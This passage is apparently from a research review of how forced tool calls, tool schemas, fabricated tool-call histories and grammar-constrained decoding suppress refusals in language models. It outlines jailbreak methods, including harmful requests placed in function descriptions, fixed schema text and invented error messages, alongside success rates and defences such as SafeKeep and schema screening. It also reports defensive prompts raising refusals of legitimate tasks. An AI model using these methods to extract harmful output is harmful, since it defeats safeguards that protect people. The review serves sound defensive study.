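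The benchmark checks each run against a list of conditions written for that task, such as whether the agent called the right functions in the right order, and gives partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points, for instance whether an email is on topic. The harm score is the average over all tasks. This is different from an attack success rate, because a score of 50% could mean that the agent completed half the tasks or that it got halfway through every task. A separate judge checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because the agent sometimes refuses after making several tool calls.

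The researchers ran the 264 public test tasks as plain requests, and then again with a forced tool call. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harm score, not forced | Harm score, forced | Refusals, not forced | Refusals, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 40.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4 | 29.5 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 26.9 | 85.2 | 80.3 |
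| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused without a forced tool call, so forcing one could barely reduce its refusals. Claude 3 Opus was unusual because its harm score doubled while its refusal rate stayed almost the same.

The published figures contain enough information to work out what happened. If r is the refusal rate, the harm score H is a weighted average of the score on runs without a refusal, H_n, and the score on runs with one, H_r:

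H = (1 − r) × H_n + r × H_r

H_r can be calculated from the paper's figures for H, r and H_n. For Claude 3 Opus it rises from about 4% without forcing to about 20% with it, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about zero to 12%. Of the 13.4 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained, nearly 10 came from runs in which the model also refused. It probably made the required call, earned partial credit, and then declined to continue. About half of GPT-4o's gain came from such runs, but only about a quarter of Claude 3 Haiku's, so Haiku mostly carried on with the task. These shares are too high if the refusal judge mislabelled some completed runs as refusals. The forcing probably covered only the start of each run, since a refusal rate of 80% would be hard to explain if every turn had to be a tool call.

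How much harm the first call does depends on the tool. In several of the published examples it is a web search, and an agent that searches and then refuses has done little harm. If the first call sends a threatening message, a later refusal doesn't undo it. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that models often recover partway through a harmful reply, and that this matters much more for agents than for chatbots, because a chatbot may already have given the information away by then. GPT-4o sometimes recovered without refusing, by writing a respectful message after an initial tool call when the task asked for an insulting one.

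The results were similar on a private set of 132 tasks that the researchers had kept away from public APIs. Forcing an initial tool call raised the harm score from 45.3% to 57.2% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 3 Opus, the refusal rate rose from 66.7% to 77.3%, but the harm score also rose, from 15.8% to 25.8%.

The forced call was a fairly weak attack. A jailbreak template (prompt wording meant to prevent refusals), adapted from one for chatbots, raised GPT-4o's harm score to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 68.7%. Claude 3 Haiku was the exception, because the forced call tripled its score while the template lowered it to 6.6%.

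Another experiment in the same paper suggests why the text before a call matters. Without an attack or forced calls, the researchers told GPT-4o to reason about its planned function calls before making them. Its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7%, and its harm score fell to 32.8%. A general instruction to think step by step had almost no effect. A forced call leaves no room for this kind of reasoning before the first action, but the researchers did not test the reasoning instruction with forced calls. They also had no access to forced calls for the Gemini and Llama models.

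### An answer inside one argument

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, designed an attack that relies on forcing the model to call a function. The attacker, who is also the one calling the model, writes the tool definition and puts the harmful request in the function's description, along with some ordinary jailbreak wording. The user's message only tells the model to call the function, and the model writes its answer as the text of a required argument.

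They tested six models on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. With one try per request, the attack success rate ranged from 58% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 98% on Mixtral 8x7B. With up to five slightly different tries, it ranged from 86% to 100%. Five independent tries at 58% each would have succeeded on almost 99% of requests, but Gemini's rate was 86%, so some requests were evidently harder than others.

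The researchers changed the setup in two further runs. In one, they switched the tool choice to automatic and changed nothing else. In the other, they pasted the function definition into an ordinary chat message. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Forced call | Automatic | Same text in a chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 2 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 34 | 0 |
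| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 32 | 4 |

The attack on GPT-4o went from 49 successes in 50 requests to one, a drop too large to be sampling error. The single success is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the models made the call in automatic mode. If a model replied to the bare instruction with a question, that would count as a failed attack even though the model hadn't refused anything.

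Wu and colleagues interpret the chat column as evidence that developers had trained models less thoroughly for safety in tool calls than in chat. But pasting the definition into a chat message also removes the requirement to begin with a tool call, so the fall from 98% to 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines two changes. Comparing the automatic column with the chat column isolates the effect of the tool format. On GPT-4o, the format alone didn't help the attacker, with one success compared with six in chat. On Claude and Gemini, it raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, even though the models were free not to call the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that much of the change in refusal appears once a tool is merely present.

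A model forced to begin with a tool call can still refuse in prose on the next turn. Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o by asking it to repeat the call's argument in its final answer, and the attack still succeeded on 96% of requests. By then the harmful text was already in the conversation, and as Lyu and colleagues found with prefill, a model tends to continue whatever text comes immediately before. Wu and colleagues also found that the attack did not trigger Gemini's safety filter, which had blocked about a third of the requests in two comparison attacks.

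### Giving the model a way to refuse

The most informative defence in the study is a short instruction for the model to check whether the function is safe and, if it is harmful, to return an apology as the argument. Putting this instruction at the end of the function description cut the attack success rate to 0% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 10% on an older GPT-4 model. Putting it at the end of the user's message worked equally well on every model except GPT-4o, where the attack still succeeded on 50% of requests.

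So the models could tell that the request was harmful and could still refuse it in an argument of the forced call, but they seldom refused until something in the prompt told them how. OpenAI addresses the same problem in a harmless setting by advising developers to tell a model what to return when its input doesn't fit the schema.

The note is weak protection against this attacker, who writes the function description and can leave the note out. A provider could add it instead, for example in the system prompt that Anthropic's API already builds from the tool definitions. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the note and tries to get around it, or count how many harmless calls the note would disrupt.

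The paper discusses three other defences without testing them. A provider could allow only automatic calls, but developers would then have to write more precise prompts to get the calls they need. It could train models to refuse harmful function calls as thoroughly as harmful chat requests, but this requires new training data and might make ordinary calls less accurate. Or it could run safety filters on the arguments, although a determined attacker may find ways around them.

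### Why the effects differ so much in size

In AgentHarm, forcing a tool call added 9 points on GPT-4o and 13 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, it added 96 points on GPT-4o and 64 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Much of this comes from how the tasks differ. An AgentHarm task takes several steps, and the forced call is only the first, so the model can still stop on a later turn. Wu and colleagues ask for one piece of text in one argument, so once the model has written it, the attacker has all of it and a later refusal makes no difference.

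Differences in scoring widen the gap between the two studies. AgentHarm gives partial credit for a single run, while Wu and colleagues count a request as a full success if any of five tries works. With one try, their rate on GPT-4o was 80%. AgentHarm also had less room for an increase. GPT-4o already scored 48.4% without forcing and only 89.9% on the harmless versions of the tasks, so a perfect attack would have added about 41 points. In the other study, GPT-4o scored 2% under the automatic setting, so its rate could rise by up to 98 points.

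The place and wording of the request probably also matter. In AgentHarm, the harmful instruction appears openly in the user's message, safety training presumably included many like it, and the forced-call condition adds no jailbreak wording. Wu and colleagues put the request in the tool definition and surround it with jailbreak wording, so their study shows how forcing affects Claude 3.5 Sonnet when added to another attack. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that prefill alone achieved little against Claude but much more in combination with other attacks. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

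The two results also concern different dangers. AgentHarm is closer to the case where a user abuses an honest developer's agent, perhaps one that must begin with a tool call because the developer's program can't handle prose. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, the developer is the attacker. The larger numbers are more relevant to a provider who wants to know what a malicious API customer can extract, and the smaller ones to a company that runs a customer-service agent.

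### Models from 2025 and 2026

Every model in these two studies dates from 2024 or earlier, and no published study appears to compare forced and automatic calls on a newer one. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It replicated the attack by Wu and colleagues, with its released settings, on six commercial models, using the 50 harmful requests in SafeBench-Tiny and the 100 in JailbreakBench. On SafeBench-Tiny, it also tested a defensive system prompt that tells the model to inspect the whole conversation, including tool definitions, for harmful intent. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

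| Model | SafeBench-Tiny | JailbreakBench | SafeBench-Tiny with defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 98 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84 | 86 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 88 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 | 98 | 44 |

Two years after its publication, the attack still worked on most requests to three of the five newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, and GPT-5.4 refused or gave weak answers about half the time. A second judge, a classifier trained for this purpose, gave similar rates for both (32% and 4% for Claude, 50% and 48% for GPT-5.4). It is unknown how much of this depends on forcing the tool call. The original attack forces it, so the replication presumably did too, but Liu and colleagues don't state the tool-choice setting and report no automatic run of this attack.

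The defensive prompt stopped the attack completely on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but hardly affected it on GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max. The earlier safety note, by contrast, cut the rate to zero on GPT-4o. This may be because the note explains how to refuse inside an argument, while the defensive prompt only instructs the model to refuse. The requests and the position of the text also differed, so this remains a guess. The defensive prompt also raised GPT-5.4's refusal rate from 10.2% to 22.7% on 176 legitimate tasks from AgentHarm that look sensitive.

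A model that is free to write prose may still make a harmful call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with automatic tool choice, and a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the models' harmful calls. Forcing a call on Anthropic's API prevents the model from writing a refusal first, but in cases like these the refusal would not have stopped the call.

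The official API no longer allows the AgentHarm comparison on some models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 accepts forced tool calls, but Claude Fable 5.1 rejects them. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still accept them, so anyone with an API account could rerun the comparison on models that normally reason before they act.

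## Do tool definitions lower refusal when no call is forced?

Tool definitions lower refusal on many open-weight models even when no call is forced. Gemma-4-31B refused 94.5% of a set of harmful requests in plain conversation, 85.7% when the prompt also contained tool definitions, and 67.3% when the prompt told it to use the tools. No request setting forced a call, so the model could always decline in prose. A provider that withdrew forced calls would therefore remove only part of the weakness. Three studies from 2026 investigate the cause of the remaining weakness. Their findings about what models do agree fairly well, but their explanations agree less.

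### From conversation to tool use

The Gemma figures come from *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, which tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm's tasks. The baseline was a conversation without tools. One variant added only a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous agent. Two others included the tool definitions but told the model to answer in English prose, and only one of these had a system prompt that encouraged tool calls. The last told the model to use the tools to carry out the request. The researchers averaged over three wordings of each instruction and switched off reasoning where they could. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

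| Model | Conversation | Tools shown | Tools shown, calls encouraged | Told to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
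| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Without tools, the agent system prompt had no consistent effect on refusal. Showing models the tool definitions accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusal rate, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt also encouraged calls. Refusal rates in conversation poorly predicted the rates when models were told to call a tool. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B both refused about 94% of requests in conversation, but when told to call a tool, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma refused 67.3%.

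How much showing the tools lowers refusal is less certain than the table suggests, because the scoring method changes at the same point. A language model judged the replies in conversation, whereas the researchers scored the runs with tools by checking for a call to the relevant function. AgentHarm's tasks also ask for actions that a model can't perform without tools. In conversation, Gemma-4-31B declined about 77% of the harmless versions too, mostly mentioning that it lacked the tools. Only about 4% of its replies to the harmful versions gave that as the sole reason, so the baseline isn't badly inflated, but declining is often the natural answer in that setting. Comparing the last two columns avoids both problems, but it measures the effect of an instruction to call a tool, not of the definitions. That instruction lowered refusal by 3 to 44 points.

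These figures cover a single exchange. When the researchers let the models work through whole tasks, the share of runs ending in a refusal was within about 7 percentage points of the single-exchange rate for seven of the eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 31.6%, compared with 7.5% in a single exchange.

### The refusal direction

All three studies look for an explanation inside the models, using a measurement called the refusal direction. A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and updates it at every layer. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

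Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations just before the reply for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation, harmful) − (average activation, harmless)

This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. The projection of any activation h onto this direction is a single number:

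s = r̂ · h = Σ r̂ᵢ hᵢ

It measures how far the activation lies along the line from "harmless" to "harmful", and ignores everything else about it.

If the activations of the chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel had only two numbers, they might average (4, 3) for questions about the ending and (1, −1) for other questions. The difference between these averages is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project to 4.8 and −0.2, and a new question with activation (2, 1) projects to 2.0, roughly in the middle.

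Researchers can also change the activation while the model runs. Removing the direction means subtracting s × r̂, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of zero. Steering means adding a multiple of r̂. Patching sets the projection to the value it had in another run. If the projection for the same question is 4.8 in plain conversation but 2.0 when tools are present, patching adds 2.8 × r̂ to the second activation and gives (3.68, 3.24). If the lower projection caused the chatbot to reveal the ending, patching should make it refuse again.

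Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in 13 open chat models, and that adding it made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Those models are all from 2024 or earlier. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities. The name "refusal direction" is also slightly misleading, because a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests captures how the model represents harm, which may not be the same as its tendency to refuse.

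### Schemas and plain text

A tool definition adds information about what the tool does and a notation, usually JSON. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They had a language model rewrite each of 400 harmful agent requests into a harmless counterpart with as few changes as possible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in a chatbot prompt and 3% in an agent prompt.

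They then computed a refusal direction from chatbot prompts. As they added parts of the agent prompt, they tested how well projections onto this direction separated harmful from harmless requests. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Contents of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
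|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompt | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With agent role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool definitions as schemas as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same definitions as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas filled with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The plain-text version, which kept each tool's name, purpose and arguments but dropped the JSON punctuation, nesting and type declarations, restored most of the separation. Replacing the meaningful words with invented ones while keeping the schema did not. Length was not the main cause either, since a chatbot prompt padded to the agent prompt's length scored between 0.867 and 0.916.

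This is good evidence that notation affects the internal measurement, but weaker evidence about refusal itself, because Pan and colleagues don't report how often an agent refuses when its own tool definitions are in plain text. The measurement is also biased towards text that resembles a chat, because they computed the direction from chats. When they recomputed it from agent prompts, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.834, so about half of the apparent loss came from using the chat direction on agent prompts.

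Another experiment used a "schema direction", the average change in activation when a plain-text definition becomes a schema. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, this direction pointed away from refusal at every layer. Subtracting a moderate amount of it while the agent ran raised refusals from 5.0% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95.0% to 45.0%. Doubling the amount almost eliminated harmful calls, but 77.5% of the outputs were then unusable. Because subtracting this direction partly amounts to adding refusal, the results are stronger evidence that the model responds to the intervention than that schemas caused the original failure.

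*Tool Mediation* offers a different explanation. It reports that harm can still be read from the models' activations when tools are present, but that the models refuse only at a higher level of harm. Among the third of requests that the models represented as least harmful, refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools than in conversation. Tools shifted the activations along the harm direction, but no more than along randomly chosen directions.

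The two accounts are more similar than they seem. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, a direction taken from conversations scored 0.947 on conversations and 0.809 on prompts with tools, while a direction taken from the tool prompts scored 0.892 on tool prompts. Pan and colleagues found almost the same pattern. Both sets of results suggest that the model still represents harm when tools are present, though in a somewhat different form, and that whatever normally turns this information into a refusal works less well.

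The requested answer format can affect refusal even without tools. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form, the probability that its reply began with the usual first word of a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt showed the answer options. It fell to about 0.05 when the prompt also asked for only a letter. Putting that instruction in the system prompt or the user's message made no detectable difference. A letter reveals far less than a written answer, and the evidence from the internals of a second model, Qwen3-8B, was weak. Still, the result suggests that part of the effect of tool definitions may come from asking for any narrow format.

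### SafeKeep

Pan and colleagues built a defence, SafeKeep, on their finding. It first shows the model the request with plain-text tool definitions and asks whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the answer is no, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which still gets the schemas it needs to make calls. If the answer is yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and prefills the opening of a refusal, which the model continues just as it would continue an opening prefilled by an attacker.

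The researchers also ran the same two steps with schemas in the safety check to test whether the plain text mattered. The table gives refusal rates in percent on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks.

| Model | No safeguard | Check with schemas | SafeKeep (plain text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
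| Average | 23.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 |

The plain text's average advantage over the check with schemas comes almost entirely from the two small open-weight models. The plain text was 9 points ahead on Gemini and 9 points behind on GPT-5.4-mini.

Refusals of harmless tasks help explain the GPT-5.4-mini result. The test also contained 176 harmless tasks, so overall accuracy A is the average of the refusal rate R on harmful tasks and the success rate B on harmless ones, which gives B = 2A − R. With schemas in the check, GPT-5.4-mini handled only about 57% of harmless tasks correctly, compared with 87% under SafeKeep. The schema check had made it refuse more tasks of both kinds. Across the four models, SafeKeep lowered the success rate on harmless tasks from about 98% to 89%. AgentHarm's harmless tasks deliberately resemble the harmful ones, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary use.

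SafeKeep also cut the average success rate of malicious instructions hidden in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%. A developer can add it without access to the model's weights, but it requires an extra model run. Like the safety note that Wu and colleagues tested, it can protect against a malicious caller only if the provider adds it. Pan and colleagues did not test SafeKeep against an attacker who knows about it.

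### Does restoring the signal restore refusal?

If tools cause unsafe calls by weakening an internal refusal signal, restoring the signal should prevent those calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and included 384 harmful requests in three matched versions: a chat without tools, a normal prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools and added pressure. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as requests for protected patient data without authorisation.

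The main behavioural measure is how many of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call once tools were available. The patching test measures how many unsafe calls disappear when the projection in the run with tools is set back to its value in the matching chat. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed because the model made no call |
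|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 24 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 13 | 9 |
| Command R7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 34 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 90 | 87 |

Restoring the signal by patching reversed only 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen and 20% in Mistral. The projection had fallen significantly in both models, and a lower projection predicted an unsafe call in all five models. So the signal is related to the behaviour, but its loss does not seem to be the only cause in Qwen and Mistral. Patching reversed 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma, although that figure is based on only about 40 cases. Across all five models, it reversed roughly a quarter of about 500 unsafe calls.

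Llama's 13% is weak evidence either way, because its projection hardly changed when tool definitions were added, which left patching almost nothing to restore. Some other process must account for most of its unsafe calls, or the researchers measured the wrong direction.

That second possibility applies to other models too. Removing a refusal direction should reduce refusals, but it raised them from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Arditi and colleagues also required that removing the direction barely change a model's predictions on harmless text. Of the five directions, only the one for Command R7B met that requirement. Patching reversed 34% of unsafe calls in that model (confidence interval 20% to 49%). This result, from the model with the best-measured direction, therefore also counts against a single cause, but it is based on only about 36 unsafe calls.

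Nawal and colleagues found similar variety when they steered seven open-weight models towards refusal, using a direction taken from prompts without tools. Compared with steering of the same strength in a random direction, this lowered the rate of tool calls on harmful requests by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but raised it by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was smaller or zero in the other models, in some cases because random steering had already stopped the calls or raised their rate to its ceiling. A safeguard built on one direction could therefore reduce harmful tool calls in one model and increase them in another.

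Most reversals in the patching test happened because models stopped calling tools, not because their calls became safer. Of the calls that patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. A model that makes no call has not necessarily refused. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but on another 59.5% it wrote a harmful answer without calling the tool.

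By steering harder, Gupta and colleagues could remove nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, but they also lost 87% to 90% of harmless calls. Adding explicit safety reminders to the system prompt was less drastic. Compared with a neutral prompt, it reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% on Gemma and from 37% to 11% on Llama, but only from 63% to 39% on Qwen.

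All the prompts with tools also named the tools and asked the model to use them, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording. *Tool Mediation* handles this better because one of its conditions shows the model tools but asks for prose.

### Invented errors in the history

The tool format also lets a caller fabricate earlier tool calls and results, because the caller sends that history with each request. In *Beyond the Prompt*, published in July 2026, Liu and colleagues used fabricated messages in which software seemed to reject the model's earlier calls as invalid. The target models then tended to treat their caution as an error to correct, although they could still decline in prose and sometimes did.

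Across six commercial models, the attack succeeded on an average of 99.67% of requests in SafeBench-Tiny and 98.33% in JailbreakBench. It succeeded on 98% and 91% even against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted most of the other attacks in the comparison. The attacker could make up to nine attempts but needed fewer than 1.5 on average. A reply counted as a success if a model judge scored it at least 60 out of 100 for harmfulness, and the rates fall sharply if only a score of 100 counts. When three people rated Claude's replies by the same criteria, the success rate on SafeBench-Tiny was 97%, one point below the model judge's figure.

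The same study includes one of the better-controlled tests of the tool format. The researchers repeated the attack in an ordinary conversation with the same persuasive material, and ran both versions with and without the invented history. The table gives average success rates on SafeBench-Tiny in percent.

| | Tool-call format | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| With invented history | 99.67 | 70.00 |
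| Without it | 92.00 | 42.00 |

The tool format raised the compliance rate by an average of 50 points without the history and about 30 with it, where the rate had less room to rise. The effect varied widely between models. With the history, moving to ordinary conversation cut the rate from 98% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 100% to 50% on Gemini 3 Flash, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied just as readily in conversation as in the tool format.

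The attacker is again the caller. Liu and colleagues tried the same defensive system prompt that they used in replicating the attack by Wu and colleagues. It reduced the success rate to 0% on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 20% on Gemini 3 Flash, but left it between 84% and 92% on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A provider could also keep its own record of the calls a model has made and reject any history that doesn't match. This defence would not depend on the model's judgement, but the study did not test it.

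## How can an output schema or grammar override a refusal?

An output schema can make a refusal impossible because constrained decoding blocks every token the schema does not allow. If the schema requires JSON, for example, the model cannot reply with a plain-text apology. Tool definitions and invented error messages only make a refusal less likely. Prefill and forced tool calls fix only the beginning of a reply, whereas a schema constrains the whole reply.

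### From schema to token mask

Constrained decoding adds a step between the model's scores and the choice of the next token, without changing the model or the prompt. The software first converts the caller's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines valid text. For a simple format such as a phone number, a finite-state machine can apply the rules, because it only needs to track a fixed number of states. JSON objects can be nested to any depth, and Welleck and colleagues note that they need a more complex and slower parser.

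In the loop described in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the software checks at each step which tokens in the vocabulary could be added to the reply so far without breaking the rules. It records the results in a mask, with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for each blocked one, then sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and samples from the rest. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so some systems compute a mask in advance for each state the parser can be in (such as "after a field name, before its value") and look it up when needed, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

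The remaining probabilities have to add up to one again. Let A be the set of tokens that could still lead to a valid reply. For a token v in A, the new probability is, as Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) write in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*,

p_G(v | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) = p(v | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) ÷ Σ_{u in A} p(u | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁)

Every token outside A has probability zero.

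Suppose a program asks a model for the water level at a river gauge that has sent no readings. Without constraints, the model starts its reply with "Sorry, I have no data" with probability 0.90, an opening brace with 0.04 and an opening square bracket with 0.01. The grammar allows only the brace and the square bracket, and requires a number inside either one. Dividing their probabilities by their total of 0.05 gives the brace 0.8 and the square bracket 0.2. The model can no longer say that it has no data, so it has to make up a water level.

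The result is the same however strongly the model preferred the excluded tokens. If the brace had started at four in a million and the square bracket at one in a million, they would still end up with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Where only one token is valid, as in the middle of a required field name, the software can append it without running the model.

The grammar also allows the token that ends a reply only where the document is complete. A model that has opened an object must continue until it has filled every required field or reached the length limit, even if it gives a probability of 0.99 to stopping. The grammar can block useful output in the same way. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that an active JSON grammar also blocks the tags that open a tool call, so an agent that must answer in a schema may be unable to look anything up first.

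Masking also gives different results from retrying until the model produces a valid reply. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) cites earlier findings that simple masking can distort a model's distribution. The river example shows how this can happen if the schema also accepts an empty list, which is an honest answer. The model starts with a square bracket 1% of the time and then always closes the list at once. It starts with a brace 4% of the time, but then it usually begins to explain that there is no reading, and it produces a valid object only one time in ten. With retries, valid objects make up 0.4% of all replies and empty lists make up 1%, so 71% of the valid replies are empty lists. With masking, 80% of replies still start with a brace, because the mask allows any token that could lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to reach it. The software then blocks the explanation and the model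 fills in a number.

### Fixed text inside a schema

A schema can limit a text field to a list of permitted values, and the list may contain only one. The software then writes that value into the reply, whatever probability the model assigns to it. This has the same effect as prefill, but it also works on APIs that don't accept prefill, and the caller can place the text anywhere in the reply.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned this into an attack in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, which appeared at the CCS security conference in November. The attacker calls the model with a harmless user message and a schema whose fixed text contains a harmful request and the start of a reply agreeing to it. The model then writes the rest of the reply in a field without fixed text. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time on nine models, six of them open-weight.

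The researchers tested three hosted models more widely, on AdvBench and four other sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT). They then had Llama Guard screen the schema before the model ran. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attack as successful only if the reply supplied the harmful content. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five sets.

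| Model | Plain request | Fixed text in the schema | Same, with schema screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 99.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3 | 98.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 90.1 | 7.6 |
| Average | 20.6 | 95.8 | 7.9 |

With the screen in place, the attack did worse than a direct request. A classifier can easily find the harmful request because it appears as readable text in the schema. On AdvBench, Llama Guard flagged 97.7% of these schemas, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 90.2%, and GPT-4o flagged all of them. A screen that read only the user's message made no difference.

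On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack worked about equally well with two engines for running the model and two libraries for enforcing the grammar, so the weakness doesn't come from a bug in one program.

In a case study of one older open-weight model, Phi-3.5-MoE, Zhang and colleagues sorted the most likely openings of its reply into refusals, safe text and harmful text. Given a direct request, the model refused with a probability close to 1, and an agreeable opening alone had little effect. Asking for JSON roughly halved the probability of refusing. With the fixed schema text, direct refusals disappeared, but safe continuations remained very likely. Harmful text became the most likely outcome only when the researchers added a system prompt, and it filled all five of the top continuations when they used harmful text from a weaker model as the fixed text.

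Constraints can remove the refusal without removing the model's tendency towards harmless content, at least in this model. That fits with shallow alignment, where training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, and with Kwon's finding that preventing a refusal does not by itself produce harmful instructions. The evidence covers only one model and a small set of continuations. The halving under JSON is probably the most useful detail for ordinary developers, because it occurred before the researchers forced any harmful text into the reply.

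Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack in early 2025. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, a widely used library for constrained decoding, who acknowledged the problem. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI and Google changed in response. The study left out Claude because Anthropic's API had no comparable schema feature at the time, but Anthropic has offered one through constrained decoding since November 2025.

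### A harmless grammar can have the same effect

Unlike the attack above, the one by Zhang, Lu and Li needed no harmful text in the schema. They asked models in plain words for malicious code and had the software enforce an ordinary Python grammar. An English refusal is not valid Python, so the models had to write code of some kind.

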